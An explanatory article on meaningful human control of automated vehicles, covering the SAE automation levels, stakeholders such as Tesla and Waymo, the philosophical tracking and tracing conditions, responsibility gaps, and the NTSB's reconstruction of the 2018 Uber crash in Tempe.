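# Meaningful human control of automated vehicles and the conflicting values of their stakeholders

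## Automated driving, the people it affects and the idea of meaningful human control

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does part or all of the driving. Some only help a driver steer and keep a distance from other vehicles, while others carry passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel. Meaningful human control is the idea that people should stay in control of such a system, and answerable for it, even when nobody operates it directly. Philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands have done much of the work on what this means for road traffic.

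### What the human has to do at each level

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016, defines the six levels usually used to classify automated vehicles. SAE's chart of the levels in SAE Update (2022) starts with what the human in the driver's seat has to do, and the levels do not measure how sophisticated the software is.

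| Level | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drive; the car only warns or helps for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Drive and supervise, with support for steering or for speed | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Drive and supervise, with support for steering and speed together | Lane centring plus adaptive cruise control |
| 3 | Take over when the system asks; otherwise the system drives | Traffic jam chauffeur |
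| 4 | Nothing, as long as the vehicle stays within set conditions | Local driverless taxi |
| 5 | Nothing, on any road and in all conditions | The same taxi, able to drive everywhere |

The big step is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the human counts as the driver even with both feet off the pedals. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page table from the US vehicle safety regulator, puts this as "You drive, you monitor." From level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions, are called an automated driving system (ADS), though some Delft papers also use that term for partial automation. Liability also moves from the driver to the manufacturer at level 3, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) cites this as one reason carmakers are backing away from that level. BMW is dropping its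 level 3 system from the revised 7 Series, and S&P Global expected Mercedes-Benz to do the same with the S-Class. Supervised cars at level 2 and driverless taxis at level 4 are therefore the two kinds that matter most in practice.

Tesla makes the best-known supervised car. Its system, which it used to sell as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now calls Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, takes over several driving tasks at once. Since April 2026, drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off the wheel while it is on, provided they stay attentive and fully responsible, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data* (2026). The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved the system, says that a car using it is not self-driving and that the driver must always remain in control. Nine other European countries have accepted the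 Dutch approval, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). EU member states may vote on a wider approval on 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's briefing *Q&A* (2026).

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the obvious example of a driverless taxi service. It operates in 15 markets and earlier in 2026 reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars. Passengers don't need to know how to drive, and in some cities they can be as young as 13 if a parent has linked their account. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars have no passengers for nearly half the miles they drive in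 California.

The levels are only a rough guide to who is in control. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that a system belongs to level 2 because its manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety, and an advanced level 2 car may be hard to tell from a robotaxi by its behaviour. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the levels. They found a mismatch between the clarity that the taxonomy provides and what those groups understand, though they add that a clearly better scheme is hard to devise. A person can therefore be formally responsible for supervising a car while poorly understanding what that involves.

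### Who can influence an automated vehicle

A stakeholder is a person or body that influences an automated vehicle's behaviour or is affected by it. Stakeholders have very unequal means of influencing that behaviour.

- The occupant of a supervised car switches the system on, sets its options and can overrule it. A taxi passenger chooses little beyond the destination.
- A pedestrian can influence the car only through what its sensors pick up: where they stand, and whether they step off the kerb.
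- A cyclist is in much the same position, but often shares the lane with the car, so that their speed and their place in the lane affect it for longer.
- Other drivers set the pace and the gaps. Tesla's system may adapt its speed to the surrounding traffic when it is unsure of the speed limit, according to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency.
- The manufacturer writes the software, decides which options the driver gets, and can change both by remote update after the sale.
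- A fleet operator decides where and when driverless cars run. It also employs remote assistance staff, who advise or instruct a vehicle that has met a difficulty. In August 2026 an industry consortium, AVSC (2026), published guidance on how to train them.
- The road authority lays out the lanes, crossings and signs with which the software has to cope.
- The regulator decides which vehicles may use the road and on what terms. In the United States this power is divided: NHTSA regulates the safety design of vehicles, and the states regulate human drivers and the operation of vehicles.

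A driver, a manufacturer, an approval authority and another country's transport ministry all helped to shape one setting in Tesla's European software. The driver could choose a speed margin of up to 50%, the percentage by which the car might exceed the limit where safety and the flow of traffic called for it. Two member states raised concerns about the margin at a European meeting in May 2026. In October the German transport minister, Steffen Bilger, announced an agreement with Tesla on a ceiling of 10%, and on 3 November the RDW approved the change, along with a reset to zero each time the car starts. Tesla Mag calculates that the highest possible setting on a French motorway with a limit of 130 km/h falls from 195 km/h to 143 km/h. A cyclist on a country road has no comparable influence over the setting, though the result matters at least as much to them.

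Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, arranges human influences on a vehicle by their distance from it. A driver is close and acts on the vehicle from moment to moment, while designers, regulators and society are far away and act through design, rules and updates. A driverless taxi has no one in the closest position, so any human control must come from people further away.

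### From autonomous weapons to a theory of control

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose around 2013 in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. The British government had told parliament that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, its Ministry of Defence wrote that an unmanned aircraft that fired based on its own sensors could be entirely legal under certain conditions.

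*Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, addressed this mismatch. It argued that a promise of human control rules out very little, because some human always sets some parameters of a mission. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack. The operator and the planners would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human would have to start the attack by a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would be accountable for the outcome.

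Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur, used similar language when he told the Human Rights Council that human beings should retain "meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group*. According to Stop Killer Robots' *United Kingdom debating killer robots*, campaigners hoped that a British commitment could lead to an international treaty.

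Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) noted in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that scholars and policymakers widely agreed on the principle of meaningful human control but lacked a detailed theory from which to derive laws or designs. The two Delft philosophers set out to supply one, starting from an account of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had published in 1998. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose agoraphobia stops them from going out to help a person in the street may fully understand that they ought to go, but the process that governs their behaviour does not respond to that reason. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

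Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this from individuals to people and machines together. They argued that when people act partly through an autonomous system, the same two tests should apply to the whole. They called their versions tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand its capabilities and their own responsibility for its behaviour. A reason here is a value, plan or fact that counts in favour of a manoeuvre, whether or not it motivates anyone at that moment. For example, the risk that a child will run out from behind a parked van is a reason to slow down even if everyone in the car is asleep.

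Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory does not require the person in control to be close to the action in space or time. Article 36, by contrast, wanted a human to initiate every attack, and some scholars likewise insisted on an operator who decides shortly before each one. Under the theory, a designer or a legislator can also have control, provided that the system responds to their reasons and somebody understands it well enough to answer for it. If control could not extend to such people, the idea would be of little use for a driverless taxi, in which nobody initiates each turn or each use of the brakes.

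They themselves drew the first implications for driving. An automated car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not an individual driver's own interpretation of either. Control also depends on the car's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if the road authority gave it a separate lane where it would never meet them. A Delft project worked on automated driving from 2017 to 2021. Its synthesis, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022), proposed that an ADS is under meaningful human control if it satisfies both conditions.

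Meaningful human control, in both weapons and cars, is a response to the worry about responsibility gaps, which are harmful outcomes for which no person can properly be held responsible. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) describes the purpose of the concept as specifying the kind of control that avoids such gaps. They can arise without any bad intent. In a military example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the programmers know the limits of a weapon but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same gap arises on the road if a carmaker's engineers and a driver take these roles.

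### Why presence and safety are not enough

Whether a driver's hands are on the wheel is a poor test of control in this sense. Before the Dutch decision, driver assistance systems that steer but require the driver to hold the wheel were already on the market, and European rules allowed approval of hands-off systems for motorways, as Traficom explains. Hand position distinguishes these two types of system, but it does not show whether the driver knows what the software will do at the next junction. An engineer far from the car may know more about that than a driver with both hands on the wheel.

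Putting a human "in the loop", that is, giving somebody a step in the process, does not ensure meaningful human control either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that the person may influence some parts of the process but not those that matter most morally, or may have too little information and too few options to do more than press a button when a light comes on. A remote assistant who has seconds to approve a manoeuvre from a poor video image would be in the loop but have this second problem.

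Safety is harder to separate from control, because protecting people is one of the purposes of control, but either can exist without the other. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 82% fewer, and the reduction is 95% for crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These are large reductions, but a very safe car could in principle be under nobody's control, so crash rates cannot settle whether Waymo's fleet satisfies tracking and tracing. The rates would be the same if nobody at the company could explain why a car yields to one pedestrian and not to the next, or if every department thought another one was responsible for the car's behavior.

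The theory has more difficulty with the reverse case, in which a person has control and endangers others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, uses it anyway to gain a military advantage, and succeeds. They count this as meaningful human control, since the weapon does what she has reason to want and she is clearly culpable. A driver who set the old Tesla margin to 50%, knowing what it did, would seem to be in control in much the same way, but only if the driver's wishes are the ones that count. If the cyclist's reasons or those behind the speed limit are relevant, the car no longer tracks the reasons it should. The definition refers to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can agree on it and still disagree about which people and reasons are relevant.

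Value alignment is agreement between what a vehicle does and what its stakeholders have reason to want. It differs from obedience to one stakeholder, because a car that does exactly what its owner wishes may be badly aligned with everyone it passes. It also differs from tracking, which requires that the vehicle's behaviour would change if its stakeholders' reasons did, whereas a vehicle can be aligned by luck.

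Somebody also has to decide whether a given vehicle is good enough to drive among these people. Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or by the manufacturer, that a vehicle meets the requirements for road use. In Europe an authority makes that finding before the vehicle is sold. The RDW, for example, examined Tesla's system for more than a year and a half, on its test track and on public roads. According to NHTSA, manufacturers in the United States test their own vehicles and certify that they comply with the federal safety standards. Occupants and cyclists don't certify the vehicle, and they may want different things from it at the same junction. This raises the questions of whether one vehicle can respond to what all of them want, and who may certify that it does.

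## Tracking: whether the vehicle responds to human reasons

Whether one vehicle can respond to what several people want depends on what counts as responding to a reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and machinery lie between the people and the effects. A car that responded well in ways nobody could verify would not meet this requirement. The "system" includes the vehicle, the people who use and design it, the road and the traffic rules.

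### The test behind the definition

The idea comes from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. They called the control that responsibility requires guidance control, and held that it depends on the mechanism behind an action, meaning the process in the person that led to the action. As Veluwenkamp restates their condition, the mechanism must lead the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on some reasons in some circumstances. The second requirement is weaker than the first, so people who sometimes fail to do what they see they should do can still have guidance control. An addict lacks it if their desires nearly always stop them from acting on the reasons they recognise.

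Whether a mechanism responds to reasons depends partly on what it would do in situations that never happen. Knowing whether a driver who stopped at a red light was responding to the light requires knowing what the same process would have led her to do if the light had been green. She doesn't need the power to change the light, because the imagined case only shows how the actual process is disposed to work.

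Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven sharpen this test with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not have held it if it were false. In their example, someone comes back from the kitchen, sees Federer beat Nadal on television and concludes that Federer has won Wimbledon. But rain has stopped play, and the channel is showing the previous year's final. Federer then goes on to win the real match too. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but she would have held it even if he had lost, so she doesn't know that he won.

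For a car passing a school, the test has two parts. The car must follow the facts, so that it would register a child at the kerb if and only if one were standing there. It must also follow the reasons of the relevant people, so that it would drive differently if they had different reasons, for instance because they had decided to make the street a play area.

Software that works with probabilities can still meet the tracking condition. No camera detects every child, so somebody has to decide how reliably the vehicle must respond for a given purpose. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* accordingly treats tracking as a matter of degree. The paper contrasts tracking with classic engineering theories of control, which focus on the causal link between a controller and a device. Tracking concerns whether the device's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons.

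### From the brake pedal to the law

"Relevant reasons" is too vague a phrase for an engineer to design with. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, tried to make it usable for dual-mode cars, which a person can either drive or switch to an automated mode. They started from a model of driving that John Michon published in 1985 and that traffic psychologists know well. Michon divided the driver's task into three levels, with the higher ones constraining the lower:

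- strategic planning, such as choosing a destination and a route;
- tactical manoeuvring, such as overtaking or turning at a junction;
- operational control, which means steering, braking and accelerating.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio found this account of control too permissive. A person who had only chosen the destination could count as controlling a car whose workings she didn't understand. Steering software could count as being in control just as a human would, although only humans can bear responsibility for what goes wrong.

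They therefore added the norms and values behind people's plans, and arranged all these reasons on a proximity scale. Proximal reasons are simple and close to the vehicle's behaviour, like the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are more general, like a society's wish for safe roads, and affect the behaviour only through more proximal ones. Only the relative order matters, so when an operator on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, the intention to steer is still the most proximal reason in the chain, even though the vehicle takes about 14 minutes to turn.

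Suppose a driver is running late for work. She is using driver assistance on a street with a limit of 50 km/h and presses the accelerator. A child is standing near the kerb ahead of her.

| Place on the scale | Reason | Whose reason | Speed it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Accelerate now | The driver's | Above 50 |
| Operational | Brake now, in case the child steps out | The child's, and the driver's too | Well below 50 |
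| Tactical | Get past the van in front | The driver's | Above 50 |
| Strategic | Reach the office by nine | The driver's | Above 50 |
| Strategic | Arrive without hurting anyone | The driver's | Well below 50 |
| Norm | Keep to the limit | The road authority's | 50 at most |
| Value | Have streets where children are safe | Society's | Well below 50 |

The driver has reasons on both sides, so the conflict is partly between her own reasons. Reasons to slow down also appear at both ends of the scale, which shows that proximity measures how directly a reason relates to operating the vehicle, not how important it is.

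Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use two rules to illustrate how software might apply the scale. The car responds to a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and it follows the most proximal reason that remains. On this street, accelerating conflicts with the limit, so the car won't exceed 50. Driving at 50 past the child conflicts with the value of safe streets, so the car slows down. Once past, it can return to 50. The driver arrives late, but she still influences the car by deciding on the route and the lane.

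The rules are only one possible policy, and a designer could instead give more weight to the driver's freedom. Their results also depend heavily on where someone has placed each reason on the scale. For example, a norm about keeping traffic moving is more distal than the intention to brake for a particular child, so under the first rule it would cancel the braking unless the child's safety also appeared further out on the scale.

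Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that the car itself need not understand reasons well enough to sort them in this way, because the understanding can lie elsewhere in the system, with the people in it or in the design. For example, a car can automatically keep to 30 km/h near schools without understanding what a child is, because the people who chose the zones and the speed have already considered why cars should slow down there.

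### How a car can obey its driver and still fail to track

In 2016 the driver of a Tesla Model S died when his car, with Autopilot switched on, hit a lorry crossing the road. The sensors had failed to recognise the lorry. Autopilot was a level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to supervise it, and Tesla argued in its defence that he had not done so despite several warnings.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that a car of this kind responds very well to its driver's proximal reasons. It turns when the driver steers, slows when the driver brakes and hands back control when the driver touches the wheel or the pedals. The car would have stopped if the man had braked in time, so it would have met the tracking condition if tracking meant only obeying inputs.

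But the driver had at least two reasons that mattered. He wanted to leave the driving to the car, as his long inactivity showed, and he wanted to arrive alive. The car responded only to the first. It didn't detect that the driver was in no position to step in, and then it didn't detect the lorry. A car designed to respond to his wish to arrive safely could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he ignored the warnings.

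Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's hypothetical case of Lucy shows what better tracking might look like. Lucy distrusts the autopilot and drives home by hand through thick fog, straight towards a wrecked car that she can't see. Her car cuts the engine and steers around the wreck. This overrides her steering but serves her more distal reason, her plan to get home safely. They conclude that more automation can sometimes mean more meaningful human control, provided that it makes the car more responsive to the relevant reasons. Lucy's car would not meet this condition if it swerved around a patch of fog that it mistook for a wreck, because it would override her without serving anyone's reasons.

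### Reasons that move people and reasons that justify

So far "reason" has covered both what people want and what they ought to do. Veluwenkamp argues that the literature on meaningful human control conflates the two. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, and on an influential view it consists of a belief and a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

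The two readings of tracking give different results for a driver who wants to do 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone because she believes she is late for a meeting. On the motivating reading, a car tracks her reasons if it speeds up when she wants to hurry and slows down when she no longer does, even if she has misread her calendar and is not late. On the normative reading, the car must respond to the actual time of the meeting, the speed limit and a child at the kerb, whether or not she has noticed them. Being late is a weak reason compared with the danger to the child, so a car that tracks the normative reasons would not do 70 even if she really were late.

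The normative reading doesn't always favour caution. Suppose the road is empty and her passenger is more seriously ill than she realises. There is then a reason to hurry that doesn't motivate her, and a car that matched her relaxed driving would fail to respond to it.

Veluwenkamp defends the normative reading by going back to Fischer and Ravizza. An addict who takes a drug does respond to motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will bring it. But she can't respond to the fact that stopping would give her a better life. If responding to motivating reasons were enough, she would be in control, and the theory would lose the distinction it was supposed to draw. A theory of meaningful human control that borrows its appeal from Fischer and Ravizza must therefore be about normative reasons too.

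This distinction is independent of the proximity scale. A driver's wish to accelerate is a proximal motivating reason and her wish to keep her job is a distal one, and she can be mistaken about whether either justifies what she does. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) also separates the two distinctions, and notes that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones.

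Veluwenkamp's argument seems right about what tracking has to mean, but it makes the condition harder to apply. A car can measure pedal pressure but not what a driver ought to do, so someone has to decide beforehand which facts count and how much. The argument also casts doubt on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict that the commander who knowingly uses her weapon unlawfully has control over it, since the reasons she acts on don't justify the attack.

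A further difficulty is that tracking may not identify who is responsible. Some proponents hold that it helps to do so, because the people whose reasons a vehicle tracks are the people in control of it. Veluwenkamp objects that many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, treat all moral reasons as agent-neutral, meaning that a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. On these theories, the child's safety is equally a reason for the driver, the engineer and the minister. A car that brakes for the child therefore tracks the reasons of all three, and its braking does not show which of them is responsible.

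Veluwenkamp describes three possible responses. Defenders of the theory can deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, which would conflict with many moral theories. They can return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's account. Or they can use only tracing to assign responsibility, so that tracking concerns only whether the vehicle behaves as the relevant reasons require. He finds the last option the most plausible.

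### Reasons built into vehicles and roads

A road authority is rarely present when a car passes a child, so its reasons have to influence the car indirectly. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) extends the proximity scale to show how this happens. Earlier work had concentrated on the people. The paper's Integrated System Proximity framework adds the vehicle and the infrastructure, each with its own range from distal to proximal. Both carry reasons that people have built into them, rather than reasons of their own.

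For the vehicle, the distal end includes the legislation it must meet and its operational design domain, the conditions for which its makers designed the automation. The proximal end includes the control software's moment-to-moment goals and its constraints. For infrastructure, the distal end includes the layout of the road, and the proximal end includes traffic signals, markings and signs.

On the street with the child, a road authority could narrow the carriageway, a manufacturer could exclude streets of this type from the operational design domain, and an engineer could set how far the software keeps the vehicle from a person at the kerb. All three would be acting for the child's safety, but some of their decisions would affect the vehicle's braking more directly than others. Calvert and colleagues admit that the exact place of some components on the scale is debatable, but think it matters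 little.

They express the designer's aim in a formula:

Reasons(ADCS) → Reasons(human) + *b*

ADCS stands for the automated driving control system, and the arrow means that the reasons built into the system should come as close as possible to human ones. The term *b* is a safety buffer for any remaining mismatch, such as extra time for a driver to take over or a request for confirmation. Since reasons have no unit here, the formula can't be used for calculation. It is mainly useful as a reminder to leave a margin where designers are unsure that the software has captured what people care about.

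The framework also covers change over time. In implicit proximal updating, the driver or the software learns from events on the road, for example to keep a larger distance after nearly hitting a braking car. In explicit distal updating, somebody outside the vehicle deliberately changes it or instructs its driver, for example through a software update or training. The cut in Tesla's European speed margin was an explicit distal update. Calvert and colleagues stress this kind of updating because designers and regulators can choose it. Learning on the road gives less assurance, since software could equally learn that pedestrians step back when it doesn't slow down.

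### Luck and unchangeable software

A sceptic could accept the scale and still think that tracking is too easy to satisfy:

1. A car satisfies tracking if its behaviour matches the relevant human reasons.
2. A car's behaviour can match those reasons by luck, or because of software that nobody is able to change.
3. Nobody has control over a car that behaves well only by luck, or whose behaviour nobody can change.
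4. Therefore a car can satisfy tracking while nobody has control over it.

The reply is that the first premise misdescribes tracking. The vehicle's behaviour must change when the facts or the reasons do, so a match in the cases that happen to occur is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and sorted new photographs without error. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a car might slow down outside a school only because its software reacts to rows of parked cars. It would slow down there every morning, but not for a child on an empty street, so it would fail the test.

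Software that nobody can change is a harder case. Suppose a sealed system brakes for every child, and the council then turns the street into a play area where cars should move at walking pace. If the car keeps its old speed whenever no child is in sight, it fails tracking because it doesn't respond to the new reason to slow down. But if its makers had foreseen play areas and everything else that could justify a change of speed, the car would seem to satisfy tracking on the normative reading, even though nobody could alter it.

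Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that they never meant tracking to be sufficient. Their theory also requires tracing, partly to ensure that there are people able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. This answers the objection to their theory as a whole, but the objection remains a problem for anyone who hopes to establish meaningful human control by observing only a car's behaviour.

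To test for luck, engineers can vary the reasons and see whether the decisions change. This is especially important for vision-language models, which process images together with text. Some driving software generates several possible paths, and engineers can have it select the one that best reflects human reasons. Vision-language models that go straight from input to decision don't expose such intermediate steps. *CARE Drive* (2026) therefore proposes to test them from the outside, by assessing whether their decisions respond to explicit human reasons in a systematic and interpretable way. Such a test can reveal when a model's decisions don't respond to the reasons it is given, but it can't rule out luck in situations the testers didn't include.

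### What tracking leaves open

Tracking does not settle whose reasons prevail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires only that the reasons be human, so a car can satisfy it while going against its driver's wishes. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a tired man, John, who comes across the same wreck as Lucy and wants to drive on. His car disables the wheel and the pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help. It tracks the legal duty to rescue and overrides John's plan to go home. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't recommend such a car, and they say reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a vehicle should track.

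The same disagreement arises in ordinary traffic. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) proposes tracking as a basis for guidelines on routine driving in which the right behaviour is unclear. Few people would doubt what the car should do on the street with the child. But if the car were behind a slow cyclist instead, the driver's appointment, the cyclist's comfort and the patience of the drivers behind would all be arguably relevant human reasons. Whether the car overtook or waited, it would track some of them.

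## Tracing: whether a person can understand the vehicle and answer for it

Suppose the car behind the slow cyclist overtakes, leaves too little room and knocks her down. She will want to know why it did that and who should have prevented it. The tracing condition requires that there be a person who can answer her.

The term "tracing" comes from the philosophy of responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time when a child steps out, but he is still responsible, because his inability traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would drive. If somebody secretly drugged his tea, responsibility traces back to that person instead. With an automated vehicle, responsibility may also trace back to an engineer, a manager or an inspector rather than the driver.

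### Role, knowledge, ability and awareness

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, apply the condition to each relevant action of the system. For each one, at least one person must have all of the following:

- a role in designing, developing or using the system;
- knowledge of what the system can and cannot do;
- the ability to do what the role demands;
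- awareness that others may rightly hold them responsible for what the system does.

A software engineer passing by may understand the car perfectly but has no role in it. The pilots in the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, could hardly answer for what a new automatic control system did, because they lacked knowledge of it. Calvert and colleagues recount in their chapter on designing traffic systems that the pilots did not understand the system or even know that the aircraft had it.

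People don't need to have the knowledge already, as long as they are in a position to acquire it. Van den Hoven argued earlier that pilots should check, before they start work, whether the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do, and that the cockpit's designers must make this check feasible. Similarly, a driver who collects a hire car with lane centring should find out whether it stops at red lights, and the manufacturer has to make that easy to discover.

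Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's original definition of tracing required understanding but not ability, although they discuss ability elsewhere. A driver who knows her car's limits and knows that she will be blamed would satisfy it even if she had only half a second to react. She would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's version, which also requires the capacity to comply with one's role.

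### Four responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that nobody can fully predict or control a machine that keeps learning, and that people are responsible only for what they can predict and control. Society would therefore have to give up either such machines or human responsibility for what they do. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think he described only one of four gaps, and that learning software is only one of the causes. Large organisations produced similar gaps long before AI, because so many people contributed to an outcome that no single person was clearly at fault.

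The gap Matthias describes is the culpability gap. People are culpable if they deserve blame for a wrong, which normally depends on what they intended, could have foreseen or could have controlled. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci imagine a driver using a carmaker's assistance system, with digital systems from a second company, machine learning from a third and data from other people's driving. Separate agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the drivers. If this car causes an avoidable crash, everyone involved may have a good excuse, because none of them could reasonably have foreseen it.

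Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain oneself when asked. The driver who passed the cyclist too closely may be unable to tell her why the car pulled out, and the engineers may be unable to explain it to each other. This gap in accountability can exist even if nobody did anything wrong.

Public accountability applies to officials, who owe explanations to a parliament, a court or the public. For example, an approval authority might approve a car based on software tests that only the manufacturer's engineers can interpret. If the authority then cannot explain to parliament why it considered the car safe, there is a public accountability gap.

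Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm and promote shared values before anything goes wrong. People can fail in this duty because they don't recognize it. An engineer, for example, may believe that her job is to provide a smooth ride and that pedestrians are somebody else's concern. People can also recognize the duty but not act on it, as when a manager knows that bored supervisors miss hazards but gives in to pressure to launch.

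### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own ADS struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was doing all the driving, and a lone operator sat in the driver's seat, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame or liability, reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

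| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to be |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
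| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The sensors worked, and the radar first detected her when the car was roughly 110 metres away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It could have predicted a crossing away from a crosswalk if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

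With 1.2 seconds left, the car no longer had room to steer around the pedestrian. This was now an emergency by Uber's definition, because avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second the software was meant to verify the hazard, or the operator to take over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun.

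When the second was up, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent the collision, and the design ruled out maximum braking if that would only make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

### What the operator, the company and the state could have done

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, intoxication and lack of knowledge of the system as factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

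Uber had set the conditions in which she worked. It had reduced the number of operators per car from two to one, which gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard. It filmed the operators but rarely checked whether they were following procedures. While Uber's software was driving, the company deactivated Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

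Arizona had no process for assessing the safety of automated vehicle tests before they began. It could have required Uber to explain how it would deal with inattentive operators, as the NTSB later recommended. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that the state's authorities had made the tests possible to attract technology companies.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged only the operator. They decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2020 they charged her with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

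In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) applied tracing to the Tempe crash and to two crashes of Teslas on Autopilot. They argue that the drivers could understand that they might have to answer for a crash, but could not monitor the system as well as their role required. The designers understood the system's limits, but the companies' disclaimers suggest that they did not fully see themselves as responsible for crashes. Each group lacked something the other had, so nobody satisfied the tracing condition.

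Their evidence about the designers is thin, because a disclaimer shows what a company wanted to avoid in court but little about what its engineers felt responsible for. Their verdict on the Tempe operator is also debatable, given the NTSB's finding about an attentive operator. If her inability to react in the last second traces back to her decision to watch a show, she resembles the drunk driver. But the same reasoning also leads back to the managers who removed the second operator, who had much longer to think about their decision.

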